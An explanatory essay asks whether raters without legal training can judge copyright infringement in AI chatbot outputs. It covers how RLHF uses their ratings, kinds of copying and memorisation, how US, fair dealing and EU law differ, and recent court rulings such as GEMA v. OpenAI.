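# Judging copyright infringement in AI model outputs without legal training

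## What a rater has to decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. Occasionally a model reproduces some of that text, such as a page of a novel, a verse of a song or a function from somebody's software. Copyright gives the owner of a work the right to object to some of this copying, but not all of it. The companies that build the models pay people, usually without legal training, to judge outputs, and use the judgements to train and test the models. If these ratings are to steer a model away from unlawful copying, the raters have to recognise it, and it isn't obvious that they can.

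### How ratings become training data

A rater sees a prompt and one or more responses, then picks the better one, gives a score or flags a problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual forms. The rater might score a single response from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent). More often, the rater compares two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of points so the rater can't call a tie. Users do a lighter version of this when they press thumbs up or thumbs down.

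In an invented case, a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on how a pop song from last year deals with regret. Response A gives a decent analysis and quotes eight lines of the lyrics, in which the singer parks outside a former partner's house, watches the kitchen light and drives home without ringing the bell. Response B makes the same points but describes the scene without quoting the lyrics. The rater prefers A because it is more vivid and the student will need to quote something anyway.

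The developer then uses that choice to train the chatbot. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains a shorter method, direct preference optimisation, in which the developer uses the same pairs to update the chatbot directly, without a reward model.

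Reward models commonly rest on an old formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If raters preferred the reply with the lyrics in 73 out of 100 comparisons like this one, the fitted scores would differ by about 1. The formula uses only the raters' choices, so the difference would be the same whether those who preferred the lyrics considered copyright and decided the quotation was fine or never thought about it.

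Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives, not necessarily correct. If both replies had reproduced the lyrics, one would still have been recorded as preferred. Degrees of preference also tend to be lost. Developers who collected answers on an eight-point scale still reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. A separate flag for copying would provide more information, provided the rater knew when to use it.

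Ratings also depend a good deal on who gives them. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered the most inconsistent raters out of two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). The study was about harm, but there's no obvious reason to expect steadier answers on copyright.

Other models now produce some of the feedback, which used to come entirely from people. According to Lambert, the exact mix behind the latest models is unknown, although the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

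The little that is known about how much checking raters can do comes mostly from Google's contractors. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that in the days of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, guidelines in some instances told them to grade answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. Android Authority reported that Google's reviewers also used to have instructions to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate, such as those on coding or maths. A request for help with an essay on a pop song doesn't look like a specialist prompt, so even a conscientious reviewer would have had little reason to skip it.

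### Kinds of copying

If the eight lines match the published lyrics word for word, the copying is verbatim. If the model changed a few words or dropped a line, the copying is near-verbatim. Copyright lawyers count both as literal copying. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reproduces a near-verbatim example, in which output from OpenAI's GPT-4 follows a *New York Times* article about taxi licences for several paragraphs. The model dropped the adjective "signature" from the description of the yellow cabs and left out a short paragraph about the city's revenue, but almost everything else is the same.

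Non-literal copying reproduces a work's plot, characters or structure without its wording. In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) had models write an "original" story that opens with a boy called Harry discovering on his eleventh birthday that he is a famous wizard. In one of the stories they print, Harry lives under the stairs at the Dursleys', Hagrid visits, and there is a shopping trip to Diagon Alley. That story shares three events and five characters with the first Harry Potter novel. Another story from the same opening introduces an old woman named Ms. Bellamy and shares none. For the pop song, non-literal copying would be a new lyric with the same parked car, kitchen light and failure of nerve, described in different words. Response B does this to a small extent, but a short description written for comment is very different from a rival song.

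Three more terms describe where copied text comes from, and people often mix them up. Memorisation means that the model's weights, the numbers set during training, contain a piece of training data in some form. Regurgitation means that memorised text appears in an output, whether or not anyone wanted it. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat extraction as intentional regurgitation, where someone sets out to get the memorised text. The student wanted an essay, so if the lyrics came from the model's weights, this was regurgitation but not extraction. If the student had typed in the opening line to see whether the model would continue the lyrics, and it had, that would have been extraction. Researchers use extraction to measure memorisation because they can't read memorised text directly from the weights.

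A rater can't see memorisation, and copied words in an output don't prove it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that if a user gives a chatbot the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and asks it to repeat the sentence, it will, whether or not the model has memorised it. A user might also have pasted the text into the prompt for another reason, or the chatbot might have fetched it from a web page. Very short matches can also be coincidence.

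None of these terms means infringement either. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a model that regurgitated an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which nobody owns. They also show pictures that ChatGPT generated of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. There was no such image for the model to memorise, but the character is recognisable enough that the pictures may raise a copyright problem.

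### Six questions about eight lines

A verdict on the student's lyrics takes six separate answers, and they call for quite different abilities.

A rater has to decide whether the lines come from an existing work, mostly by recognizing them, with a search as backup. Someone who loves the song will recognize them at once. Someone who has never heard it will see eight plausible lines about a man in a car, which the model could have made up. A quick web search will usually settle the matter for a recent hit, but it may not for a paragraph from an obscure novel or ten lines of code.

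A rater needs to look up whether the work is still under copyright. Here it's easy, because a song from last year almost certainly is. Older works are harder. Chen and colleagues wanted only books still in copyright, so they excluded those published before 1923. But by 2024, when their paper came out, US copyright had expired on books published before 1929. Their filter would have kept Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, from 1927, which Cooper and Grimmelmann use as an example of a work in the public domain. If researchers in the field can be off by six years, a rater with a queue of tasks could make the same mistake.

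The third question is whether the part taken is protected expression, as opposed to an idea, a fact or a stock phrase. Perception helps a little, but this is a legal judgement. Regret over a lost partner is an idea, and anyone may write a song about it. Eight consecutive lines with a particular car and a particular kitchen light are very probably expression. The most noticeable similarity can be one that copyright doesn't protect. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss an image model that regurgitated a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The most striking likeness is in her face, but the photographer's copyright covers the lighting and framing, not the face.

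A rater also has to decide whether the reply copied enough of the song to infringe. They can count the lines and compare them with the length of the whole song, since eight lines are a much larger share of a pop song than of a novel. But no line count works everywhere, so this is also a legal judgement. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two US decisions. One court held that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another held that a longer advertising phrase about deodorant wasn't copyrightable at all.

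A defence or a licence may still cover the copying. The rater often can't check for a licence, because deals between AI companies and music publishers are often private. Assessing a defence takes legal judgement, and many of the relevant facts don't appear on the screen. The student is writing about the song, which helps the defence, but the rater may not know whether the student will hand in the essay or sell it, or whether the chatbot is free or paid. Cooper and Grimmelmann think the same regurgitated output could be fair use from a free, non-profit service but not from a commercial one. Market substitution also matters, meaning whether someone could use the copy instead of buying or licensing the original. Cooper warns that evidence of memorisation or extraction isn't automatically evidence for or against substitution.

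The last question is which country's law applies. The student could be in Dublin, the company in California and the rater in Manila. The rater could look up where everyone is, if they had the information, but working out which law follows from that is a job for a lawyer. The answer matters because the United States has an open-ended fair use defence, whereas EU law, according to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026), works through defined exceptions. The length of protection also varies from country to country. A rater who answers the other five questions without settling this one has probably assumed the law of their own country, or a version of American law picked up online.

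### Rules in place of law

Companies can spare raters most of this by giving them a rule. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain. The compliant reply declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the key themes, while the reply that prints the lyrics counts as a violation. A rater could apply this rule in a few seconds when a user simply asks for a whole song's lyrics.

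The Model Spec's lyrics example doesn't settle the student's case, because the response quotes eight lines rather than the full lyrics, and does so within the kind of analysis that the example's compliant reply offers. That leaves the general instruction to respect creators' intellectual property while being helpful, which two sensible raters could read in opposite ways. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, with a small number of examples that often sit near a decision boundary. Lambert observes that outsiders don't know how the rules are turned into instructions for raters.

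The company's purpose in asking for the rating also matters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or have a kind of authority, as part of a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In the first role, the right answer on the eight lines is whatever OpenAI would have said, and the company can overrule the rater freely. In the second, the rater gives evidence on whether the reply infringes, and Coyne notes that factual matters typically call for some credentials, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. In the third, a representative group could legitimately decide that chatbots ought to quote lyrics in essays, but that decision would only show the company what people want from a chatbot and wouldn't make the quotation lawful.

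Coyne recommends that designers split ratings into separate dimensions and choose the right sort of rater for each. That seems clearly right for copyright. Anyone with a search engine can check whether the lines come from a real song, but someone with legal training should judge whether quoting them in an essay excuses the copying. Scharrenberg and Sun consider review by legal experts or trained annotators too slow and expensive for continuous checks on deployed models, so they propose using a language model as the judge. They concede that legal experts still need to validate the link between its scores and actual infringement.

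Few studies have tested feedback raters on copyright directly. Other sources include statutes, a growing number of court rulings on model outputs, experiments in which lay people judge whether two works are too similar, surveys of what the public believes about copyright, and studies of how often experts agree with one another. Computer scientists have measured memorisation and tested automated judges, and some companies and research groups have published feedback datasets whose labels anyone can inspect. Conclusions about raters still have to rest largely on evidence from jurors, survey participants and lawyers, none of whom is quite in the rater's position. A juror has both works at hand, a judge's instructions and days of argument from each side. A survey participant typically answers a question about copyright, so at least knows that copyright is the subject. The rater of the student's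 essay has one prompt, two replies and perhaps a few minutes, and may never have heard the song.

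## How the law differs between the United States, fair dealing countries and the European Union

No statute in any of these places sets how many lines of a song a chatbot may quote. Courts decide whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe and, if so, whether a defence excuses it. The three systems differ on both points. They also differ on whose reaction counts when a court compares two works, which matters a lot for raters. American courts ask how an ordinary person would respond, whereas Canadian judges, and EU judges on some questions, consider how someone more knowledgeable would respond.

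### The ordinary listener in American law

The American test goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing his tunes for hits such as "Don't Fence Me In". In a commentary for an online archive of music cases, Cronin finds only occasional similar motifs in the songs, such as four shared notes near the start of one pair. The appeals court let Arnstein go to trial anyway, and Judge Jerome Frank's opinion set out two steps that American courts still use.

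The owner first has to show copying in fact, meaning that the defendant copied the work and didn't arrive at the same result independently. Defendants seldom confess, so a jury usually infers copying from the defendant's access to the work and the similarities between the two works. Arnstein had sold more than a million copies of one composition, so Porter could well have heard it. Without evidence of access, the similarities have to be so striking that they rule out coincidence. Expert witnesses can help by breaking the two works into their parts, which lawyers call dissection.

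The second step is unlawful appropriation, because some copying is lawful. Frank wanted the jury to decide whether Porter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had wrongfully appropriated something of Arnstein's. Frank reasoned that copyright protects a composer's income, and that a popular composer's income comes from the lay public, so the opinions of trained musicians are irrelevant. He therefore excluded experts and dissection from this step.

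For the student's eight lines of lyrics, access would mean that the song was in the chatbot's training data or that the chatbot found it online. A rater can't check either, but eight consecutive identical lines are striking enough that the rater doesn't need to. At the second step, an untrained rater who likes pop music is more or less the person Frank had in mind.

Ordinary listeners don't know which parts of a song copyright protects, so they may react to a stock phrase that anyone can use. Judge Clark dissented in *Arnstein* for roughly this reason. Cronin reads the dissent as a charge that Frank had the test backwards, since experts are most useful in explaining what is protectable. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) found that judges also give juries little help, with instructions that go little further than telling them to consider both the quantity and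 the importance of what the defendant took. One court it cites called the comparison "virtually devoid of analysis". Other courts want the ordinary observer's reaction to be spontaneous and immediate. The paper also reports experiments on whether people can make this comparison without other information influencing it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has its own version with two tests, and a copyright owner has to pass both. The extrinsic test objectively compares protectable expression after filtering out unprotected elements, and it allows experts. The intrinsic test is subjective and depends on whether a reasonable lay observer would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". The court drew the framework from a 1977 case about McDonald's characters and gave it its present form in 1990.

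That framework may not last. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeff Sedlik's 1989 photograph of Miles Davis and tattooed it on a friend's arm. In January 2024 a jury found that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar. Three appeal judges upheld the verdict two years later because precedent left them little choice, although one of them, Judge Johnstone, called the tattoo "100% exactly the same". Judge Wardlaw objected that a test of total concept can't be right when the Copyright Act denies protection to concepts. Someone who teaches the tests said "it's just all vibes" in the Bloomberg Government article *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*.

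In June 2026 the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's opinion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). The court heard argument on 29 September but had not ruled when the National Law Review published *Evaluating “Total Concept and Feel”*. Sedlik wants an objective comparison that judges can review. The law professors supporting Von D reply that this would turn the test for infringement into a test for copying alone.

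The jury in that case answered a single question on substantial similarity, so nobody knows whether Sedlik failed the extrinsic test, the intrinsic test or both. The National Law Review suggests that litigants ask for separate questions. A rating form with only one box marked "copyright problem" would also leave the reason for each rating unclear.

Most American appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit use a more holistic ordinary observer test, though all of them filter out unprotectable material at some point. The Ninth Circuit is unusual mainly because it treats the lay reaction as a separate requirement, and failing it can defeat a claim even if the other requirements are met.

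### Fair use

A defendant who loses on similarity can still argue fair use. The defence is in section 107 of the Copyright Act, under the heading *Limitations on exclusive rights* in the US Code. It opens with purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching and research. The words "such as" are important, because they leave the list open. Courts then weigh four factors, which the University of Rochester summarises for its students:

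1. what the defendant used the work for, and in what way
2. what kind of work it is
3. how much the defendant took, and how important that part was
4. what the use does to the original's market or value

The leading case on the first factor is the US Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". According to the US Copyright Office's summary, the appeals court had presumed the parody unfair because it was commercial, and thought the group took too much by taking the "heart" of the song.

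The Supreme Court disagreed. It said judges should consider how far a new work is transformative, meaning that it adds new expression, meaning or message and doesn't merely replace the original. A parody also has to copy something recognisable, and the heart of a song is what listeners recognise. The Court was satisfied that 2 Live Crew hadn't taken too many of the lyrics. Even after full argument from both sides, it expressed no opinion on whether the group had copied too much by repeating the bass riff, and sent that question back to the lower courts, along with the question of market substitution.

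Nearly thirty years later, in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made clear that new expression isn't enough by itself. Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the magazine publisher Condé Nast. The Court considered only that licence. The photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him, and the foundation was charging for its version. The first factor therefore went against the foundation, which offered no independent justification for copying the photograph, according to Stanford University's summary, *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith*.

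A parody has such a justification when it targets the original, but satire, which borrows a work to mock something else, needs some other reason for the borrowing. The law firm Loeb & Loeb points out in its 2023 note on *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts Inc v Goldsmith* that the justification matters most where the new work shares the original's purpose or could substitute for it.

Judges assess the particular use as well as the work, so using the same picture can be fair in one context and unfair in another. Quoting eight lines of a song in a close reading serves a different purpose from displaying them on a karaoke screen.

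It isn't obvious, though, whether the purpose that counts is the student's, which is to study, or the AI company's, which is to sell a service. In 1996 an American appeals court refused to let a Michigan copy shop that sold photocopied course readers rely on its student customers' educational purposes. A chatbot company would have to explain why its position is better than the copy shop's.

### Fair dealing

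In the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, a defendant infringes by copying the whole of a work or a "substantial part" of it. British judges have long treated this as a matter of quality more than quantity, so a short passage can be substantial if it contains enough of the author's skill. In 2000 the House of Lords held, in a dispute over fabric designs, that the judge should decide whether the copied part is substantial in relation to the claimant's work, so differences in the rest of the new design don't help the defendant. The Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test, which compares the overall feel of the two works, could produce the opposite result.

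Canada's Supreme Court has moved even further from Frank's lay listener. In *Cinar v. Robinson* (2013), a dispute over a children's television series, it approved comparing the works from the standpoint of someone with the senses and knowledge to appreciate all their relevant aspects, including the less obvious ones. The trial judge could hear experts on this. A Canadian court might therefore find copying that an ordinary viewer or rater would miss.

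An Australian case shows how much listeners can miss. The flute riff in Men at Work's 1981 hit "Down Under" includes two bars of the children's round "Kookaburra Sits in the Old Gum Tree". The owner of the round sued only after the connection came up on a television quiz in 2007. The courts found that two of the round's four bars were a substantial part of it and that the band's song infringed.

A defendant who has used a substantial part of a work needs a defence. The fair dealing defence has two stages. The use must be for a purpose listed in the statute, and it must also be fair.

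Britain's list covers non-commercial research and private study, criticism or review, quotation, reporting current events, caricature, parody or pastiche, and illustration for teaching. The quotation defence, added in 2014, also covers quotations made for purposes other than criticism or review. But the work must already be available to the public, the extract must be no longer than its purpose requires, and the user must normally name the title and the author. An essay that quotes a song and names the singer but not the songwriter might not meet that last condition.

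Canada lists research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review and news reporting. Its courts read the list generously. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), publishers objected to a law library that photocopied cases and articles for lawyers. The Supreme Court held that the copies were for research and that the dealing was fair. It also called fair dealing a user's right, which judges shouldn't interpret restrictively, and gave six factors for fairness:

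- the purpose of the dealing
- its character, such as whether the user made one copy or many
- the amount taken
- whether the user had a reasonable alternative to copying
- the nature of the work
- the effect of the dealing on the work

Four of these resemble the American factors. The question about alternatives has no separate American counterpart, and it would matter for a chatbot that could have described the lyrics instead of quoting them. In 2012 the same court accepted that song previews of thirty to ninety seconds in an online music store were for research, because shoppers used them to decide what to buy. The court considered the shoppers' purpose, not the store's. This contrasts with the Michigan copy shop case and gives an AI company a better argument in Canada than in the United States, although a court would still have to find the company's dealing fair.

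Australia's main fair dealing purposes are research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, news reporting, legal proceedings or advice, and access for people with a disability. For research or study only, the law sets a rough allowance of a tenth of the pages, or one chapter, of a published book of at least ten pages. For a published text in electronic form, the allowance is a tenth of the words, which for most pop songs would be well short of eight lines.

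In fair dealing countries, a use qualifies for the defence only if its purpose is on the statutory list, however fair it seems. Suppose somebody in Melbourne asks a chatbot for the full chorus of a song to print inside a friend's birthday card. There is only one copy, it isn't for sale, and the songwriter probably loses nothing. An American judge could consider all of these facts. An Australian judge would first have to find a listed purpose, and a birthday card isn't study, review, parody or news. The court would therefore never reach the question of whether the use was fair, which is where the lack of harm would matter.

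Only the legislature can add a purpose to the list. Britain had no parody defence until 2014, so a parodist there had to fit the work under another listed purpose or argue that it didn't take a substantial part of the original. A list lets people see in advance which purposes qualify, but it leaves some harmless uses unlawful. That is one reason the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a move to fair use in 2013. Australian governments have kept the list since then.

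### Eleven words and the European standard

EU law developed largely from a case about newspaper cuttings. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned articles, searched them for its customers' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, had to decide whether copying an eleven-word extract could count as reproducing part of a work.

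In *Infopaq*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an eleven-word extract is protected by copyright if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Copyright doesn't cover single words, but an author can be creative in choosing, arranging and combining them. The Court left the Danish judges to decide whether the extracts in the case met this test. Copying eleven words therefore doesn't always infringe, though *Infopaq* is commonly misread to mean that it does. Eleven words of a good lyric may be creative enough to be protected, but eleven words of a weather report probably aren't.

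The CJEU restated the standard in December 2025, in a case about tables and modular furniture. According to its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a work must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. To establish infringement, a court must find that the defendant reproduced creative elements of the work in a recognisable way. Whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression is irrelevant.

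That last point makes EU law quite different from "total concept and feel". It is also hard to reconcile with Scharrenberg and Sun, who describe European doctrine as a test of substantial similarity and include overall impression among the factors that courts weigh. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026), regards recognisability as a new and potentially significant requirement, and uses the case to show how EU and British law have diverged since Brexit. British courts had already adopted *Infopaq* before Brexit, so a short extract can be a substantial part in the UK too.

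The EU's exceptions form a closed list, like fair dealing. Three of them matter most for model outputs.

The quotation exception covers purposes such as criticism or review. The quoted work must already be lawfully available to the public, the user must name the source and author where possible, and the quotation must be no longer than its purpose requires. In its first ruling on the Kraftwerk case, described below, the CJEU added that the user must enter into a dialogue with the quoted work. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* gives the Court's examples: illustrating an assertion, defending an opinion or allowing an intellectual comparison. The student's essay does this if it discusses the eight lines rather than using them as decoration.

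The Court defined parody in *Deckmyn* (2014), after a Flemish politician reworked the cover of a well-known comic book. A parody has to evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it and express humour or mockery. Unlike the American parodist in *Campbell*, a European one doesn't have to make fun of the original; the politician's target was the mayor of Ghent. National judges must still balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the owner's interests, which can include not being associated with a discriminatory message.

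### Kraftwerk and the meaning of pastiche

Until recently, it was unclear what the third exception, pastiche, covered. The answer came from a dispute over a two-second sample. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took a rhythm sequence from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" and looped it under "Nur mir", a hip-hop track by Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk sued in 1999. According to Klassen-Rock (2026), the case, *Metall auf Metall*, went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice five times, to its Constitutional Court, and to the CJEU twice.

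In its first ruling, in 2019, the CJEU sided with Kraftwerk, holding that a record producer can object to even a very short sample unless the new track alters it so much that the ear can't recognise it. Mondaq's *Music Sampling and Pastiche* explains that Germany then introduced an express exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, effective from 7 June 2021. A Hamburg court held that the sample was a lawful pastiche from that date. Kraftwerk appealed, and the German judges asked the CJEU what "pastiche" meant.

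In the second *Pelham* judgment, of 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice rejected the idea that pastiche covers every creative use of protected material. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works, be noticeably different from them, and use some of their characteristic protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. Open imitation of a style, tribute, and humorous or critical engagement can all qualify, but plagiarism and hidden imitation can't.

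Under the CJEU's judgment, the artist's intention doesn't matter. It is enough that someone familiar with the original would recognise the pastiche. The judgment adds that this person must have "the requisite intellectual understanding", which IPKat suggests in *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) may introduce a new fictional character to intellectual property law. A rater who has never heard the original song would not meet this standard.

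The German court applied the ruling on 3 September 2026 and found for Pelham. Mondaq's *Kraftwerk Sampling Ruling* reports that the judges saw a dialogue in the move from electronic music to hip-hop, and thought that listeners who knew the original could recognise the borrowed rhythm. The sample affected Kraftwerk's rights, but the pastiche exception made the same sample lawful from June 2021.

How far this helps anyone else is uncertain and, according to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, will depend largely on whether national courts read "dialogue" broadly or narrowly. The commentary also questions what purpose the parody exception still serves, since humorous engagement with a work now seems to count as pastiche too. The category could matter in a case like "Down Under", whose flute riff would have a decent claim to be a tribute in Germany, while Australia's list of fair dealing purposes includes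 neither tribute nor pastiche. Britain lists pastiche, but its courts don't have to follow the new judgment.

These exceptions also vary between EU member states. The 2001 copyright directive let each state choose whether to adopt them. A 2019 directive made the parody and pastiche exceptions compulsory, but only for certain online uses, as Mondaq's *Second CJEU ruling in the Pelham case defines the notion of pastiche* explains. Germany chose to apply them to all uses. A rater who knows only that a user is in the EU may therefore not know which exceptions are available.

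### Where the 160 characters come from

People looking for a safe length to copy sometimes cite 160 characters of text, a figure from Germany's 2021 law on upload platforms, which are services such as YouTube where users post material for the public. The 2019 EU directive requires these platforms to try to keep unlicensed works off their sites once owners have identified them, but forbids them to block lawful quotations and parodies. Automatic filters can find a match but can't reliably detect whether it is a parody.

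German law requires platforms to presume that a use is lawful if the upload contains up to 160 characters of a text, makes up less than half of the work, combines it with other content, and earns the uploader little or nothing. Similar limits apply to video, sound and images. The platform leaves the material online until any complaint is resolved, and owes the authors payment in the meantime. An early draft from 2020 went further and included a copyright exception for small uses of up to 1,000 characters. The legislature dropped that exception and kept a lower limit as a setting for upload filters.

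The 160-character limit governs only what a platform does before anyone has properly examined the upload, and the owner can still prove infringement. The eleven words in *Infopaq*, for example, would come to perhaps 65 characters and could still be protected. A chatbot that writes a reply for one user isn't an upload platform, although the presumption might apply if the user then posted the reply on one. The student's lyrics would exceed the limit anyway, since eight lines of 35 characters come to 280.

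### Three outputs under three systems

None of the cases above involved a chatbot, and courts have only begun to apply these rules to model outputs. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* leaves discussion of liability for infringing outputs to a planned Part 4. The discussion below therefore applies general rules to invented examples and assumes that nobody has a licence.

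The first output is the student's essay with eight lines of lyrics. The second is a comic version of the same song, in which the singer watches the kitchen light for so long that he gets a parking ticket. It keeps three lines of the original and makes fun of his self-pity. The third is a five-line function that checks whether a date falls within a range and is identical to one in somebody else's software. A developer pastes it into a paid app.

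| Output | United States | UK, Canada and Australia | European Union | Where the answers part, and what is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay quoting eight lines | Probably infringing without fair use. Criticism and study help the defence; a paid chatbot and a market for licensed lyrics hurt it. | Probably a substantial part. Quotation or criticism may cover it in the UK; study or criticism in Canada and Australia; also education in Canada. | Probably protected expression. Quotation covers it if the essay discusses the lines, names the source and quotes no more than it needs. | Leaving out the songwriter's name can defeat quotation in the UK and EU, but has no such automatic effect in the US. Uncertain everywhere: whether eight lines are too many, and whether the company can rely on the student's purpose. |
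| Parody keeping three lines | Good fair use argument, because the joke is about the song. | All three list parody, but the court must also find the dealing fair. | Parody or pastiche probably covers it, subject to national law and a fair balance. | Similar answers here. They part if the song is only a vehicle for mocking a politician: harder in the US, easier in Canada and Australia, which list satire, and possible in the EU under *Deckmyn*. Uncertain: how many original lines are too many. |
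| Five lines of code in a paid app | No protection if the task dictates the code. If it is original enough, fair use is still possible. | Infringing only if the lines are a substantial part. If they are, no listed purpose obviously fits. | Protected only if the lines show free and creative choices. If they do, quotation, parody and pastiche don't help. | Routine code is probably free everywhere. They part over original code, where only the US has an open-ended defence. Uncertain: whether five lines can be original enough. |

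The code is the hardest of the three to judge by eye. A five-line function this simple can be written in only so many sensible ways, so there may be nothing to protect, but the line count alone doesn't settle the question. In Oracle's US lawsuit against Google, a jury found that Google had infringed by copying a nine-line function called rangeCheck, out of millions of lines of code, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2014. In 2021, the Supreme Court decided in the same lawsuit that copying about 11,500 lines of a different kind of code, the declarations that let programmers call on ready-made functions, was fair use.

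The essay is probably the easier case, at least for an ordinary student. All three systems allow some quotation of a song in order to discuss it. They differ mostly on conditions that a rater might not think to check, such as whether the reply credits the lyricist.

### What the reply leaves out

Even a rater who had learned all three systems would lack facts needed to apply them, such as the user's purpose. In Britain, the difference between private study and commercial research can decide whether there is a defence at all, and in the United States, under *Warhol*, the particular use is central. Pastiche is the main exception, because the CJEU has made intention irrelevant. A rater could in principle recognise a pastiche from the text, but only if they knew the work it draws on.

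Location doesn't appear in the output either. EU courts generally apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, so identical replies to users in Dublin and Toronto can get different verdicts. The date can matter as much as the country, as it did in the Kraftwerk case.

A licence would make a defence unnecessary, for code as well as lyrics. Software can often be copied on certain conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice with the code. A rater can see that the five lines came without a notice, but can't tell which project they came from or what its licence requires.

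The effect on the market is the hardest factor for a rater to see. American courts consider what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread, even if one student receiving eight lines wouldn't hurt the songwriter. Canadian courts consider the effect on the work when they assess fairness. EU law has a similar safeguard, the three-step test, under which an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. IPKat notes that the CJEU didn't explicitly consider this test in the second *Pelham* judgment. To judge the effect of the student's reply, a rater would have to know how many other people had received the same lyrics, and whether they would otherwise have gone to a site that pays for them.

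## Court rulings on text, lyrics, music and code produced by models

Courts have begun to rule on model outputs, including song lyrics, pop melodies, summaries of books and news articles, and computer code. These rulings allow a rough check on whether raters without legal training, given the original and the output side by side, would reach the same result as the judges. Nobody seems to have tried this with the litigated outputs, so any answer has to be inferred from what the judges compared and what they had to decide.

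### Lyrics on request

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The prompts simply asked ChatGPT for the lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the chatbot had reproduced large parts of them verbatim. The Munich court largely agreed on 11 November 2025.

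ChatGPT got some of the lyrics wrong and filled the gaps with invented lines. This didn't help OpenAI, because the court asked whether the original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable in the output and found that they always were, as Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that attributing the altered lyrics to the real authors violated their personality rights.

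The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court also counted memorising the lyrics in the model as a separate act of reproduction. A reader cannot see this copying in the output. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

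A lay reader with the printed lyrics would almost certainly have agreed with the court about the outputs, because a famous song is still easy to recognise with a few wrong lines. It is less clear that the same reader would have called the outputs unlawful, since anyone can find these lyrics on the web in seconds. The ruling is also of little help in judging the student's essay. GEMA's prompts asked only for lyrics, so the outputs contained no analysis for the lines to illustrate.

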